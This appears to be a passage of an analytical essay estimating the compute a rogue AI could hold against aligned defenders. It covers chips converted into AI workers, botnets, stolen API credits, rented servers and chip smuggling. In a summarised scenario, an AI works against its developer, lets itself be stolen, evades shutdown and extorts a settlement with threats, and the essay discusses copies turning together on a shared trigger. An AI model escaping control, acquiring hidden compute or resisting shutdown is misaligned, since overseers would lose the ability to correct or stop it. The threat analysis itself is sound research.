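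The figures could change quickly in a crisis. Barten and Martin acknowledge that defenders may have legal access to money, workers and help from the authorities, which a rogue AI might struggle to get. A government could also give defensive AI wider powers, though they warn that looser rules could themselves be a threat. In the Washington exercise, the players took a few months to lock things down. A large share of compute is of little use to an aligned side if it gets permission to use it only after the rogue AI has acted.

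Caution could hold the defenders back even where the law doesn't. Krueger suggests that people might insist on AIs that follow simple, predictable instructions, such as an order to shoot a particular robot. The defenders could then lose to a rogue AI that planned a whole campaign at superhuman speed. The alternative is to hand the war effort to aligned AIs, but people might never be able to take that power back.

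Byrnes considers a more extreme version, in which friendly AGIs that don't accept human correction defend the world against bad ones. He also considers preventing anyone from building AGI at all, by force if necessary. He doubts that people will do either, partly because responsible people are reluctant to use AI aggressively. Giving the defending AGIs more freedom would let them use more of their 90% or 99% share, but if some of them turned out to be misaligned, people would have given up the means of stopping them.

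### One better mind

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the claim that intelligence beats numbers. Nobody can predict the exact moves the chess program Stockfish will make against a human, but everyone can be confident that it will win. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they are equally confident that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. The online supplement to their chapter on such a conflict, *We'd Lose*, calls trying to counter or contain superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair".

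In chess, a thousand amateurs voting on each move would still lose to Stockfish. If conflicts between AIs work the same way, compute that runs much weaker systems would hardly matter, and a superintelligence could win with any share large enough to run it. If true, this claim would make the ratio of compute matter less than any of the other three claims would.

However, chess players start with equal armies, whereas a rogue AI confined to a foothold would start with far fewer resources than its opponents and might depend on people for electricity and hardware. No matter how clever it was, it couldn't save a data centre from a missile already on its way. To win, it would have to avoid being found, or acquire more resources before anyone responded.

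The claim also depends on the other side having no similarly capable AI. *Book Review* notes that in the book's story of human extinction, the rogue AI, Sable, gets well ahead of every other AI, and that the story would look different if similarly capable minds opposed it. If both sides ran copies of the same model, neither would have a more capable AI, and the number of copies on each side would matter again.

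If the rogue side had the newest model, the aligned side's usable advantage would depend on how much of its compute ran a model nearly as good. If only 1% did, a rogue side with 10% of all compute would have about 11 times as much running top-level AI as the aligned side, and a rogue side with 1% would have about the same amount. The aligned side could improve its odds by running its better models on more of its hardware.

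Specialisation may also help the larger side, as the commenter on *The Bullseye Framework* argued. Another commenter replied that even an unspecialised AI might surpass the most intelligent and specialised humans, given enough time. That may be true, but a large aligned side would also have specialised AIs, and the rogue AI would have to surpass them too.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could think faster, work without breaks and copy itself almost instantly. Their argument, like a similar one in Cold Takes, requires enough hardware to run a great many copies. It therefore better supports the view that a large rogue population could win than the view that a small foothold is enough.

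Sable itself starts with a lot of compute. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commercial study guide, its developer runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Eight of those chips would take about 46 years to do the same calculations. If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, the 200,000 are about 1.25% of the 16 million, close to the 99 to 1 test case. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video version of the story, in the book Sable can think as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The notes list this among several abilities that today's most powerful models don't have but might plausibly gain within a few years.

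## What a share of compute buys in workers and speed

The 200,000 chips on which Sable thinks as a single mind could instead run millions of separate copies of a model, each with its own task. To compare two sides in a conflict, it helps to convert their chips into human-speed workers, meaning AI copies that each think at about the speed of one person. The conversion depends on how many operations a chip can do per second, what fraction of them it does in practice, how many a model needs to produce each piece of text, and how fast a person thinks.

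### From chips to workers

An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but a chip running a model achieves only part of this because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes it achieves between 5% and 30% of the peak. At 10%, an H100 does 200 trillion useful operations a second.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of a word long. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, often a small fraction of the total. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. An H100 running that model produces about 1,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI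 guesses that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters.

Nobody has a good measure of how fast a person thinks in tokens. Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens. If human speed is 10 tokens a second, a round figure between the two, one H100-equivalent can run 100 human-speed workers.

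The table applies this to the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and to 10% and 1% of them.

| Model and how it works | All 16 million | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters | 1.6 billion workers | 160 million | 16 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 530 million | 53 million | 5.3 million |
| 100 billion, ten times as many tokens per task | 160 million | 16 million | 1.6 million |
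| 10 trillion active parameters | 16 million | 1.6 million | 160,000 |
| 10 trillion, ten times as many tokens per task | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |

Dean expected the largest models of early 2027 to have about 10 trillion active parameters, so the lower rows are plausible. If both sides run the same model in the same way, the ratio between their workforces stays at 9 to 1 or 99 to 1 whichever row is right. But in Deitchman's guerrilla model and under Hirshleifer's difference formula, the winner depends on the size of the forces as well as their ratio, so a thousandfold uncertainty about size also makes it uncertain who wins.

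The table includes rows with ten times as many tokens because AI models often write out far more reasoning than a person needs to reach the same result. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has timed skilled people on software tasks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on one of these tasks that takes a person an hour. An AI worker running at human speed produces 36,000 tokens an hour, so it would need between about three and 28 hours.

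Epoch AI combined this approach with a direct comparison of token counts. It estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models in 2025, enough for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. Each digital worker would do as much as a person does in an eight-hour day, on the tasks that AI could do. An older method, which divides a company's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. At the rate in Epoch AI's estimate, 10% of the world's compute would supply about 23 million workers and 1% about 2.3 million.

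Longer reasoning can be worth the extra compute if it improves the answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) measures this by the cost per correct answer, which is the cost per token times the number of tokens, divided by the fraction of answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right half the time after 1,000 tokens and 80% of the time after 4,000. It uses 2,000 tokens per correct answer with the shorter reasoning and 5,000 with the longer. A side that can easily check its answers, as an attacker often can by trying them, should prefer the shorter reasoning, while a side that can't risk a single mistake may need the longer.

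### What long tasks do to the count

The conversion above leaves out context, which is everything a model has to take into account when it writes the next token, including its instructions, the documents it has read and its own earlier work. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* uses the same rule of two operations per parameter, but warns that the rule is accurate for short answers and not for models that reason at length.

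Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does the fuller calculation for all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, a model with 32 billion active parameters that anyone can download, and adjusts the result to fit 111 real runs of a closely related model. The next table converts its estimates into numbers of workers, each running at 10 tokens a second, for requests that each produce 1,000 tokens of output.

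| Tokens of input per request | Output tokens a second | Workers on all these chips | On 10% of them | On 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion | 200 million | 20 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 600 million | 60 million | 6 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 50 million | 5 million | 500,000 |

For the same chips and model, the simple conversion gives about 25 billion tokens a second. That is close to the estimate for short requests and 50 times too high for the longest. Epoch AI puts the average request in AI coding work at around 25,000 tokens of input, and says a session can easily reach several hundred thousand. An AI breaking into a network, or searching one for intruders, would also have to keep track of a lot of information, so the lower rows probably fit a conflict better.

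Long contexts require more computing resources partly because the model stores data about every earlier token. For Kimi K2.6, this data takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. The chips must hold it all in fast memory and read it again for every new token. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), memory can fill up while the chip still has spare arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth, and this is an extremely important limit on running AI agents.

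Memory also limits what a rogue AI could do with a small amount of compute. Eight H100s have about 720 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, which leaves 220 gigabytes to store the context of running copies. A rogue AI on eight hidden chips could therefore run nearly 800 copies on short tasks that need 8,000 tokens of context each, or about 50 copies on long projects that need 128,000.

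### Many copies or fast ones

Before a chip produces a token, it has to read the model's parameters from memory. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 in a little under a millisecond. Copies that run together in a batch share each read, so adding more copies adds very little time at first.

In Epoch AI's idealised version of the calculation, with short requests, one copy running alone on the rack would produce about 1,150 tokens a second. If 869 copies shared the rack, each would produce about 770, or about 670,000 in total. Running one copy alone therefore makes it 1.5 times as fast but loses more than 99% of the rack's output. Beyond about 870 copies, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each further copy slows the others without raising total output.

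Real systems gain less from batching than they would if requests shared every cost perfectly. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from eight simultaneous requests to 48 reduced costs by a factor of 2.6, whereas perfect sharing would have reduced them by a factor of six.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out the best achievable trade-off between speed and cost. In one example, a machine with eight H100s serves Llama 3 70B, an open model, at 70 tokens a second to each user, using 15% of the machine's computing power. That amounts to about 120 copies of the model, each working at seven times human speed, or a little over 100 human-speed workers per chip.

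Dean compares two ways of using 1,000 of the specialised chips he expected in 2027, each with the computing power of 100 H100s. The chips could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Making each copy 30 times faster reduces the number of copies by 99.8% and the total output by about 93%. The figure of 440,000 is probably too optimistic, because Dean calculated it from the chips' memory alone. At two operations per parameter per token, that many copies would need twice the chips' peak 8-bit rate, so they could run at that speed only with less precise arithmetic and almost no idle time.

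Speed also has a limit that more chips don't remove. When Epoch AI compared its calculation with real systems, it had to add a delay of about five thousandths of a second for each step. A copy that writes one token per step therefore can't exceed about 200 tokens a second, or about 20 times human speed. Most companies probably get around this in part by having a small, quick model guess several tokens ahead for the large model to check. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple writing speed at a given batch size.

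A side with 99 times as much compute as its opponent can run many more copies of an AI, but it can't make one copy think 99 times as fast. Suppose an attack needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. At 200 tokens a second, the reasoning takes a little over eight minutes, whether the attacker has 1% or 99% of the world's compute. Defenders who need an equally long chain of reasoning to respond can't finish sooner by using more chips, but they can try many responses at once and prepare some in advance.

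Thinking faster helps less when the work involves waiting for something else. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei expects a powerful model to absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world and other software may respond too slowly for it to use all that speed. A rogue AI that had to wait for a factory to deliver parts would gain little from finishing its plans in a minute instead of an hour.

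### Earlier estimates and current ones

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky estimated on his blog Cold Takes that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same compute that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036 and relied on a forecast of how much compute its training would take. *Counting AGIs* quotes a smaller figure for a model that already existed, about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running at 10 words a second each.

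Recent estimates start from hardware that companies have made or ordered. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, the most capable ones, or billions on efficient open models. If Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million for 2036 is right, this memory could already run a substantial share of that number on frontier models. A tenth of the memory would be enough for between 3.3 million and 17 million frontier agents. A rogue side with 1% of it could run between 330,000 and 1.7 million, which is closer to the workforce of a large city.

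Current use is smaller than capacity. Google recently reported processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its services. If eight ninths of those are input, as Epoch AI supposes, Google's models write about 130 million tokens a second, about as much as 13 million workers would at human speed. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that this was about a million tokens of output per employee per day, or roughly four times what a person thinks in a working day.

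### Why nine times the workers don't do nine times the work

A side with nine times as many workers can finish nine times as many separate tasks in the same time, but it may gain much less if the tasks are all parts of one project. Suppose that repairing a widely used program takes 99 hours of work that any number of workers can share and one hour of steps that have to happen in order. Ten workers finish in 10.9 hours and 90 workers in 2.1 hours, about five times as fast. But 1,000 workers take 66 minutes and 9,000 take 61, so the same 9 to 1 advantage saves only five minutes when both sides have many workers.

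Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers doesn't speed up research proportionally. A robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it adds, because they have to identify, build and test each improvement, usually over several rounds. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. Researchers also have to divide the work, learn from one another's results and combine them, which gets harder as their numbers grow.

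Copies of one model also tend to share mistakes, which is why Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI copies can start with identical knowledge and share their notes instantly, so he expects a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. In a conflict, the aligned side might be more varied than a rogue side that consists of one model, because it could include models from different companies.

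A shortage of the other resources that workers need can also hold them back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula from economics in which AI research needs both researchers and computers for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. With the values it uses, unlimited researchers on a fixed amount of hardware would make progress only about 30 times as fast. If researchers and hardware have equal weight in the formula, nine times as many researchers make progress 2.7 times as fast, and 99 times as many make it six times as fast. A side with a large share of compute would do better than this, but only if it used some of its chips to run more experiments instead of using them all for workers.

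There is little direct evidence on how well large groups of AI agents cooperate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on an AI safety problem and shared their findings in a forum. After 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they had closed 97% of the performance gap they were given. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. This suggests that a small group of agents can coordinate well enough to be useful, but it doesn't measure the benefit of working in parallel, because there was no comparison with one agent working nine times as long. Trammell proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents to find where extra ones stop helping, and says that hardly anyone has studied the question.

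### Chips with other work to do

A rogue AI has no customers, and it can use all its compute for the conflict. AI companies use most of their compute for other things. Dean's best guess was that a leading company in 2025 used 40% of its compute for training, 20% for generating training data, 5% for experiments, 3% for AI researchers, 30% for customers and 2% for monitoring what its AI systems were doing. He expected monitoring to use 4% by the end of 2027.

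If the rest of the aligned side's compute were divided in the same way, and only monitoring opposed the rogue AI when the conflict began, an aligned side with a 90% share would be using 1.8% of the world's compute against the rogue side's 10%. With a 99% share, it would be using about 2% against 1%. The aligned side could improve these ratios quickly, since the hardware that trains a model can also run it. If it used 44% of its compute against the rogue AI, about the fraction that OpenAI used to run models in 2025, it would have an advantage of about 4 to 1 with a 90% share, or 44 to 1 with a 99% share.

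Reassigning chips might become harder. Judging by Epoch AI's proxies, demand for tokens is growing about tenfold each year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing only 3.4-fold. If that continues, few chips will be idle when a conflict starts, and reassigning chips to it will mean taking them from paying customers, perhaps a hospital or an electricity company. People would accept this in an obvious emergency, but they would be slower to accept it if the only sign of a rogue AI were unexplained network traffic.

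### Old software on good chips

Better software lets the same chips do more, so a rogue side with outdated software has a smaller effective share of compute than its nominal share. A rogue AI's software might be outdated because it has to run an open model, or because its developer has built something better since it escaped.

The best open models are several months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K2.6, scored eight points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points are worth about seven months. Comparing release dates gives a similar gap, because Kimi K2.6 scored about the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months before GPT-5.5.

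To convert months into compute, we need to know how fast AI is becoming more efficient. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware. Dean estimates that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year, which leaves a factor of about 9.3 for other causes. Most of that probably comes from better models and better ways of running them, though lower profit margins may account for some.

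On these figures, a rogue AI with software seven months out of date needs about 3.7 times as much compute for the same result. The table shows how its effective share falls as its software gets older.

| Age of the rogue side's software | Extra compute needed for the same result | Effective share from 10% | Effective share from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | None | 10% | 1% |
| 4 months | 2.1 times | 5.0% | 0.48% |
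| 7 months | 3.7 times | 2.9% | 0.27% |
| 12 months | 9.3 times | 1.2% | 0.11% |

A year's lag sets a rogue AI back almost as much as starting with 1% of the world's compute instead of 10%. Its share of the hardware also shrinks as the world builds more chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a rogue AI that started with 1% and added no chips would have about 0.2% a year later, before counting any lag in software.

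These calculations probably overstate the penalty for old software in some conflicts and understate it in others. Progress on maths and games may be faster than progress at hiding or at breaking into computers, in which case old software would be less of a disadvantage to the rogue side. But an older model may be unable to do some tasks, however much compute it uses or however many copies it runs. The rogue AI could also improve its own software, but with fewer workers and fewer chips for experiments, it would normally progress more slowly than its opponents unless it could steal their discoveries.

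If the rogue AI is a copy of its developer's newest model, the aligned side may have the older software. If that software were seven months behind on average, the aligned side's 9 to 1 advantage would shrink to about 2.5 to 1, and a 99 to 1 advantage would shrink to 27 to 1.

Several of these effects can apply at once, so the last table starts from the two test splits and adds three assumptions in turn: the aligned side commits 44% of its compute, the rogue side runs seven-month-old software, and each side's results grow with the square root of its effective workforce. The square root is only an illustration of diminishing returns.

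| | 90 to 10 | 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal advantage | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Aligned side commits 44% of its compute | 4 to 1 | 44 to 1 |
| Rogue side's software is also seven months old | 15 to 1 | 160 to 1 |
| Results also grow with the square root of workers | 3.8 to 1 | 12.6 to 1 |

With diminishing returns this strong, multiplying the aligned side's nominal advantage by 11 multiplies its productivity relative to the rogue side by only about 3.3. If the rogue AI had up-to-date software instead, the bottom row would be 2 to 1 and 6.6 to 1.

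## How much compute a rogue AI could hold

The 10% and 1% shares used so far are assumptions, and how realistic they are depends on how the rogue AI gets its hardware. An AI that has left its developer and runs on stolen, rented or bought compute would probably start with far less than 1%. But if a widely used model is misaligned, the rogue side starts with the hardware already running it, which could be 10% or more.

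### The world's stock and its owners

By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold and about 16 million were running. The number sold is the best comparison for figures on chips that people own or have smuggled, and the number running is the best comparison for figures on compute in use.

Google owned about 5 million, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The share held by the five largest American owners rose from 63% in early 2024 to the 71% mentioned earlier, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the owners of a significant minority of the world's compute only as "other" customers.

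If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, about 40 million H100-equivalents would have been running by late 2026. The largest single site at that time, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.1 million by Epoch AI's estimate, or 2.8% of the total. The five largest sites together had about 11%. An AI that seized all of Colossus 2 and nothing else would face about 35 times as much compute as it held.

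Sites of that size are hard to hide. In the 99 to 1 test case, the rogue side has 160,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 136 megawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2, whose hardware draws 946 megawatts. That is nearly three times the 50 megawatts that Epoch AI considers enough for a small city such as Albany, New York. Epoch AI finds data centres with satellite images and building permits, but its *AI data centers* covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, so anyone searching for a rogue AI with public information alone would not know where most of that compute was.

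### The smallest cluster that can run a frontier model

An escaped AI first needs hardware that can run it. Kimi K2.6, the open model with a trillion parameters, barely fits on one server with eight H100s. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the size Dean forecast for early 2027, would take up 5,000 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter and fill seven or eight such servers. The connections between those servers would also have to be very fast, because every token has to pass through the whole model before the next one can start.

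This rules out most hacked computers. Suppose an AI spread those 5,000 gigabytes over home computers with 8 gigabytes to spare on each. It would need 625 of them in a chain, and if each took 20 milliseconds to pass its results to the next, one token would take 12.5 seconds. The AI would think roughly 125 times more slowly than a person. The chain could work on many separate streams of text at once, which might suit a long search through documents but not a conflict that required quick responses. It would also break whenever somebody switched off a computer, unless another one held the same piece of the model.

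Smaller models avoid the problem, since one with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a single good gaming card. But it would be less capable than the best open models, which are much larger. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed those models six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber skills. A rogue AI that handed its work to a smaller model would also have to trust that model to share its goals, which is the same alignment problem its developer failed to solve.

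### Stolen and rented compute

The largest known networks of hacked computers, or botnets, contain millions of machines. In 2024, the US Department of Justice said it had broken up one called 911 S5, which it linked to more than 19 million internet addresses. If each address were a separate computer with a thousandth of an H100's power, the network would amount to 19,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.12% of the 16 million. If one computer in a hundred also had a gaming card with a third of an H100's power, the cards would add about 63,000 more, bringing the total to roughly 0.5%.

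Both figures are high estimates, since one computer can use several addresses over time and many are switched off at any moment. Criminals who hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency have built smaller networks. The security company Proofpoint reported in 2018 that one such network, Smominru, had infected more than 526,000 machines. If each machine had a thousandth of the compute of an H100, the network would have 0.003% of the world's compute. These precedents suggest that a rogue AI could get at most well under 1% of the world's compute by hijacking computers, and nearly all of that hardware could run only small models.

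Thieves can also steal access to hardware that other people run. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, a code that lets a program use a paid AI service. The attackers were outsiders, not AI agents that METR was testing. They used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The security company Okta mentions another organisation that lost nearly $1 million in a similar way.

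We can convert these sums into hardware using what OpenAI pays for compute. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, as its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That works out at roughly $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. At that price, $600,000 rents about 600 H100-equivalents for three weeks, or 0.004% of the world's running compute. The thieves probably had less than that, because the price of credits includes the seller's profit.

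Stolen credits also give a thief little control over the compute. They pay for answers from the developer's models, which run on the developer's machines, and the developer can cancel the key. A rogue AI could use the credits to get help with its work but not to run itself.

Renting whole servers would give the AI more control, but a large share would be expensive. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, 1,600 of them, or 0.01% of the total, would cost about $28 million a year, and a 1% share would cost about $2.8 billion. The price could be much higher, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, perhaps at a large premium. A successful criminal group might manage $28 million a year, but spending $2.8 billion would make the AI one of the biggest cloud customers, and its suppliers would want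 to verify its identity.

### What chip smuggling shows

The best evidence that someone can secretly gather a large amount of AI hardware is the smuggling of chips into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of all AI compute ever sold, with an interval of 1.5% to 8%.

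The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents reported as smuggled in indictments and news stories, then adjusts for false reports and unnoticed cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. For the first, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from 10% to 80% of it has been discovered. Epoch AI also found a further clue in trade records. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

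The total of 3% overstates what one rogue AI could gather, because those chips went to many buyers, so a single operation is a better comparison. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of a server company of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.7% of the world's compute. The indictment explicitly states that about $510 million worth reached China. If no more than that arrived, the operation moved about 0.15% of the world's compute there.

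Those smugglers had advantages that a rogue AI might lack. They were people with company jobs who could sign contracts and load lorries, and selling the chips isn't illegal in China. Large orders still attracted attention. When one broker arranged a $120 million purchase, its size prompted Nvidia staff to inspect whether the equipment was properly installed.

Smaller orders were also routine. One seller said that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s could hold four or five copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model. So the need for enough chips to hold one copy is a serious obstacle to an AI that has only hacked home computers, but not to one with human helpers and a few million dollars.

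These precedents suggest that an escaped AI would begin with between a few servers and a few tenths of a percent of the world's compute. To reach 1%, it would have to obtain more than the largest known smuggling scheme did, or acquire more compute after escaping. A rogue AI might be better at stealing compute than any human criminal, so these precedents don't set a firm upper limit.

### A developer's whole fleet

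A misaligned model that is already in wide use runs on hardware its developer has bought or rented, so it doesn't have to acquire any. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used by the five best-equipped developers in December 2025, as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the world's running compute | Share at the ends of the 90% interval |
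|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 8% to 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 6% to 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 5% to 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 4% to 10% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 3% to 4% |

So a single leading developer's fleet matches the 90 to 10 test case. If all five developers' models were misaligned and took the same side, they would hold 38% of the compute, and the rest of the world would have only 1.6 times as much.

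A developer's whole fleet is an upper estimate of the compute a misaligned model would run on at first. Only about half of OpenAI's compute ran models in 2025, so its models used something like 5% or 6% of the world's compute at any time. But OpenAI's figure leaves out copies that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. A model that also carried out its developer's research might be able to redirect the training hardware.

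The developer could stop the model by switching the hardware off. OpenAI's main suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, could also cut the power to their own buildings without OpenAI's agreement. The rogue side might therefore keep its 11% only until people realised what was happening. An escaped AI on a few hidden servers would start with perhaps a ten-thousandth as much hardware but might keep it for months.

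### Why copies of one model might turn together

These figures assume that all copies of a misaligned model act as one side. There is good reason to expect this, because the copies have the same parameters. If training gave one of them a hidden goal, it gave the rest the same goal. They would also tend to reach the same decision from the same information. If each copy decided to act once some public event took place, such as the announcement of its replacement, they could all act on the same day without exchanging a message.

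This makes the risk different from that of a few criminals in a crowd. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training makes OpenAI's model misaligned. If that chance applied to each copy separately, about 5% of the copies would be misaligned. They would have about 0.5% of the world's compute, and the other copies could help catch them. If the chance applies to the model as a whole, there is a 95% chance that no copy is misaligned and a 5% chance that the rogue side has the entire 11%. The rogue side's average share is the same in both cases, but only the second can produce a 90 to 10 conflict.

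The same reasoning applies to several developers. If each of the five independently had a 5% chance of producing a misaligned model, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one did and about a one in three million chance that all five did. But their training methods and data are similar, so the same flaw could affect all five, and the chance of facing a rogue side with 38% of the compute could be as high as 5%.

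Copies do differ in their tasks, their instructions and their evidence about whether they are in a test. One may be correcting a spreadsheet while another controls a company's servers. Each copy might also have a goal that concerns only its own task, such as getting a high score. A million copies would then have a million separate goals and no strong reason to help one another.

Differences between copies would also make a secret harder to keep. Suppose a million copies are running, all waiting for the right moment, and each has a one in a million chance per day of misjudging it and acting early. On any given day, there is a 63% chance that at least one acts early. Within a week, this is almost certain. So a model that intended to turn on its developer would probably show signs of it beforehand, and the rogue share would depend on whether anybody noticed those signs and withdrew the model.

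### Compute in the AI Futures Project's scenario

The AI Futures Project's scenario of superhuman AIs competing for control combines the two cases, since its main rogue AI, Agent-4, begins inside OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and then loses its place there. OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against it. Agent-4 could copy itself out of the company, but treats this as a last resort because it would have little compute, no powerful allies and no excuse if caught.

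Instead, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it. The leading Chinese model, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and the two form a single organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies inside a Chinese company. The rogue side thus gains compute through an alliance between different models, as well as through the shared goals of copies. When the United States and China both shut Agent-4 down, it spreads to a handful of cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud companies. It then publishes its parameters and offers its services to governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, decide to run it on their national computers.

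The scenario doesn't specify how much compute these hosts have, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate for China. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's compute, and the smuggled chips bring China's share to about 9%. A rogue AI that won over the Chinese government could therefore start near the 90 to 10 split without hacking any data centres. In the scenario, the United States tries to keep other governments from hosting Agent-4 by offering to share 15% of its AI compute with those that let American inspectors check their large data centres.

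The American side's greater compute eventually decides the race. Its aligned model, Elara-3, catches up, and Agent-4 and its Chinese partner put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They use the threat of drones and engineered viruses to get a settlement that promises them three quarters of outer space, a much larger share than their strength on Earth would justify.

To enforce the settlement, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months. Intelligence agencies hope that they have kept undeclared compute below 5% of the original total. If all 5% were running Agent-4, the shutdown would have cut its disadvantage in compute from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, because only 10% of the world's compute would still be running openly. The players in the Washington exercise faced a more extreme version of the same problem.

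The scenario is a story about what its author thinks is most likely to happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape it, says he finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he takes it seriously. The scenario's most useful suggestion about compute is that an escaped AI might get far more of it from governments that want its help than it could steal.

### Ranges and their uncertainty

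The last table shows each route's share of the world's compute and the odds a rogue AI would face if everyone else used all their hardware against it.

| Source of the rogue side's compute | Share of the world total | Odds against the rogue side |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credits, on the scale of the METR theft | 0.004% | 27,000 to 1 |
| The largest known botnet, on generous assumptions | 0.1% to 0.5% | 800 to 1 down to 200 to 1 |
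| The largest alleged smuggling scheme | 0.15% to 0.7% | 700 to 1 down to 140 to 1 |
| All the chips smuggled into China | 1.5% to 8% | 70 to 1 down to 12 to 1 |
| All of China's AI compute | 7% to 13% | 13 to 1 down to 7 to 1 |
| One leading developer's fleet | 8% to 14% | 12 to 1 down to 6 to 1 |
| Five leading developers' fleets | 38% | 1.6 to 1 |

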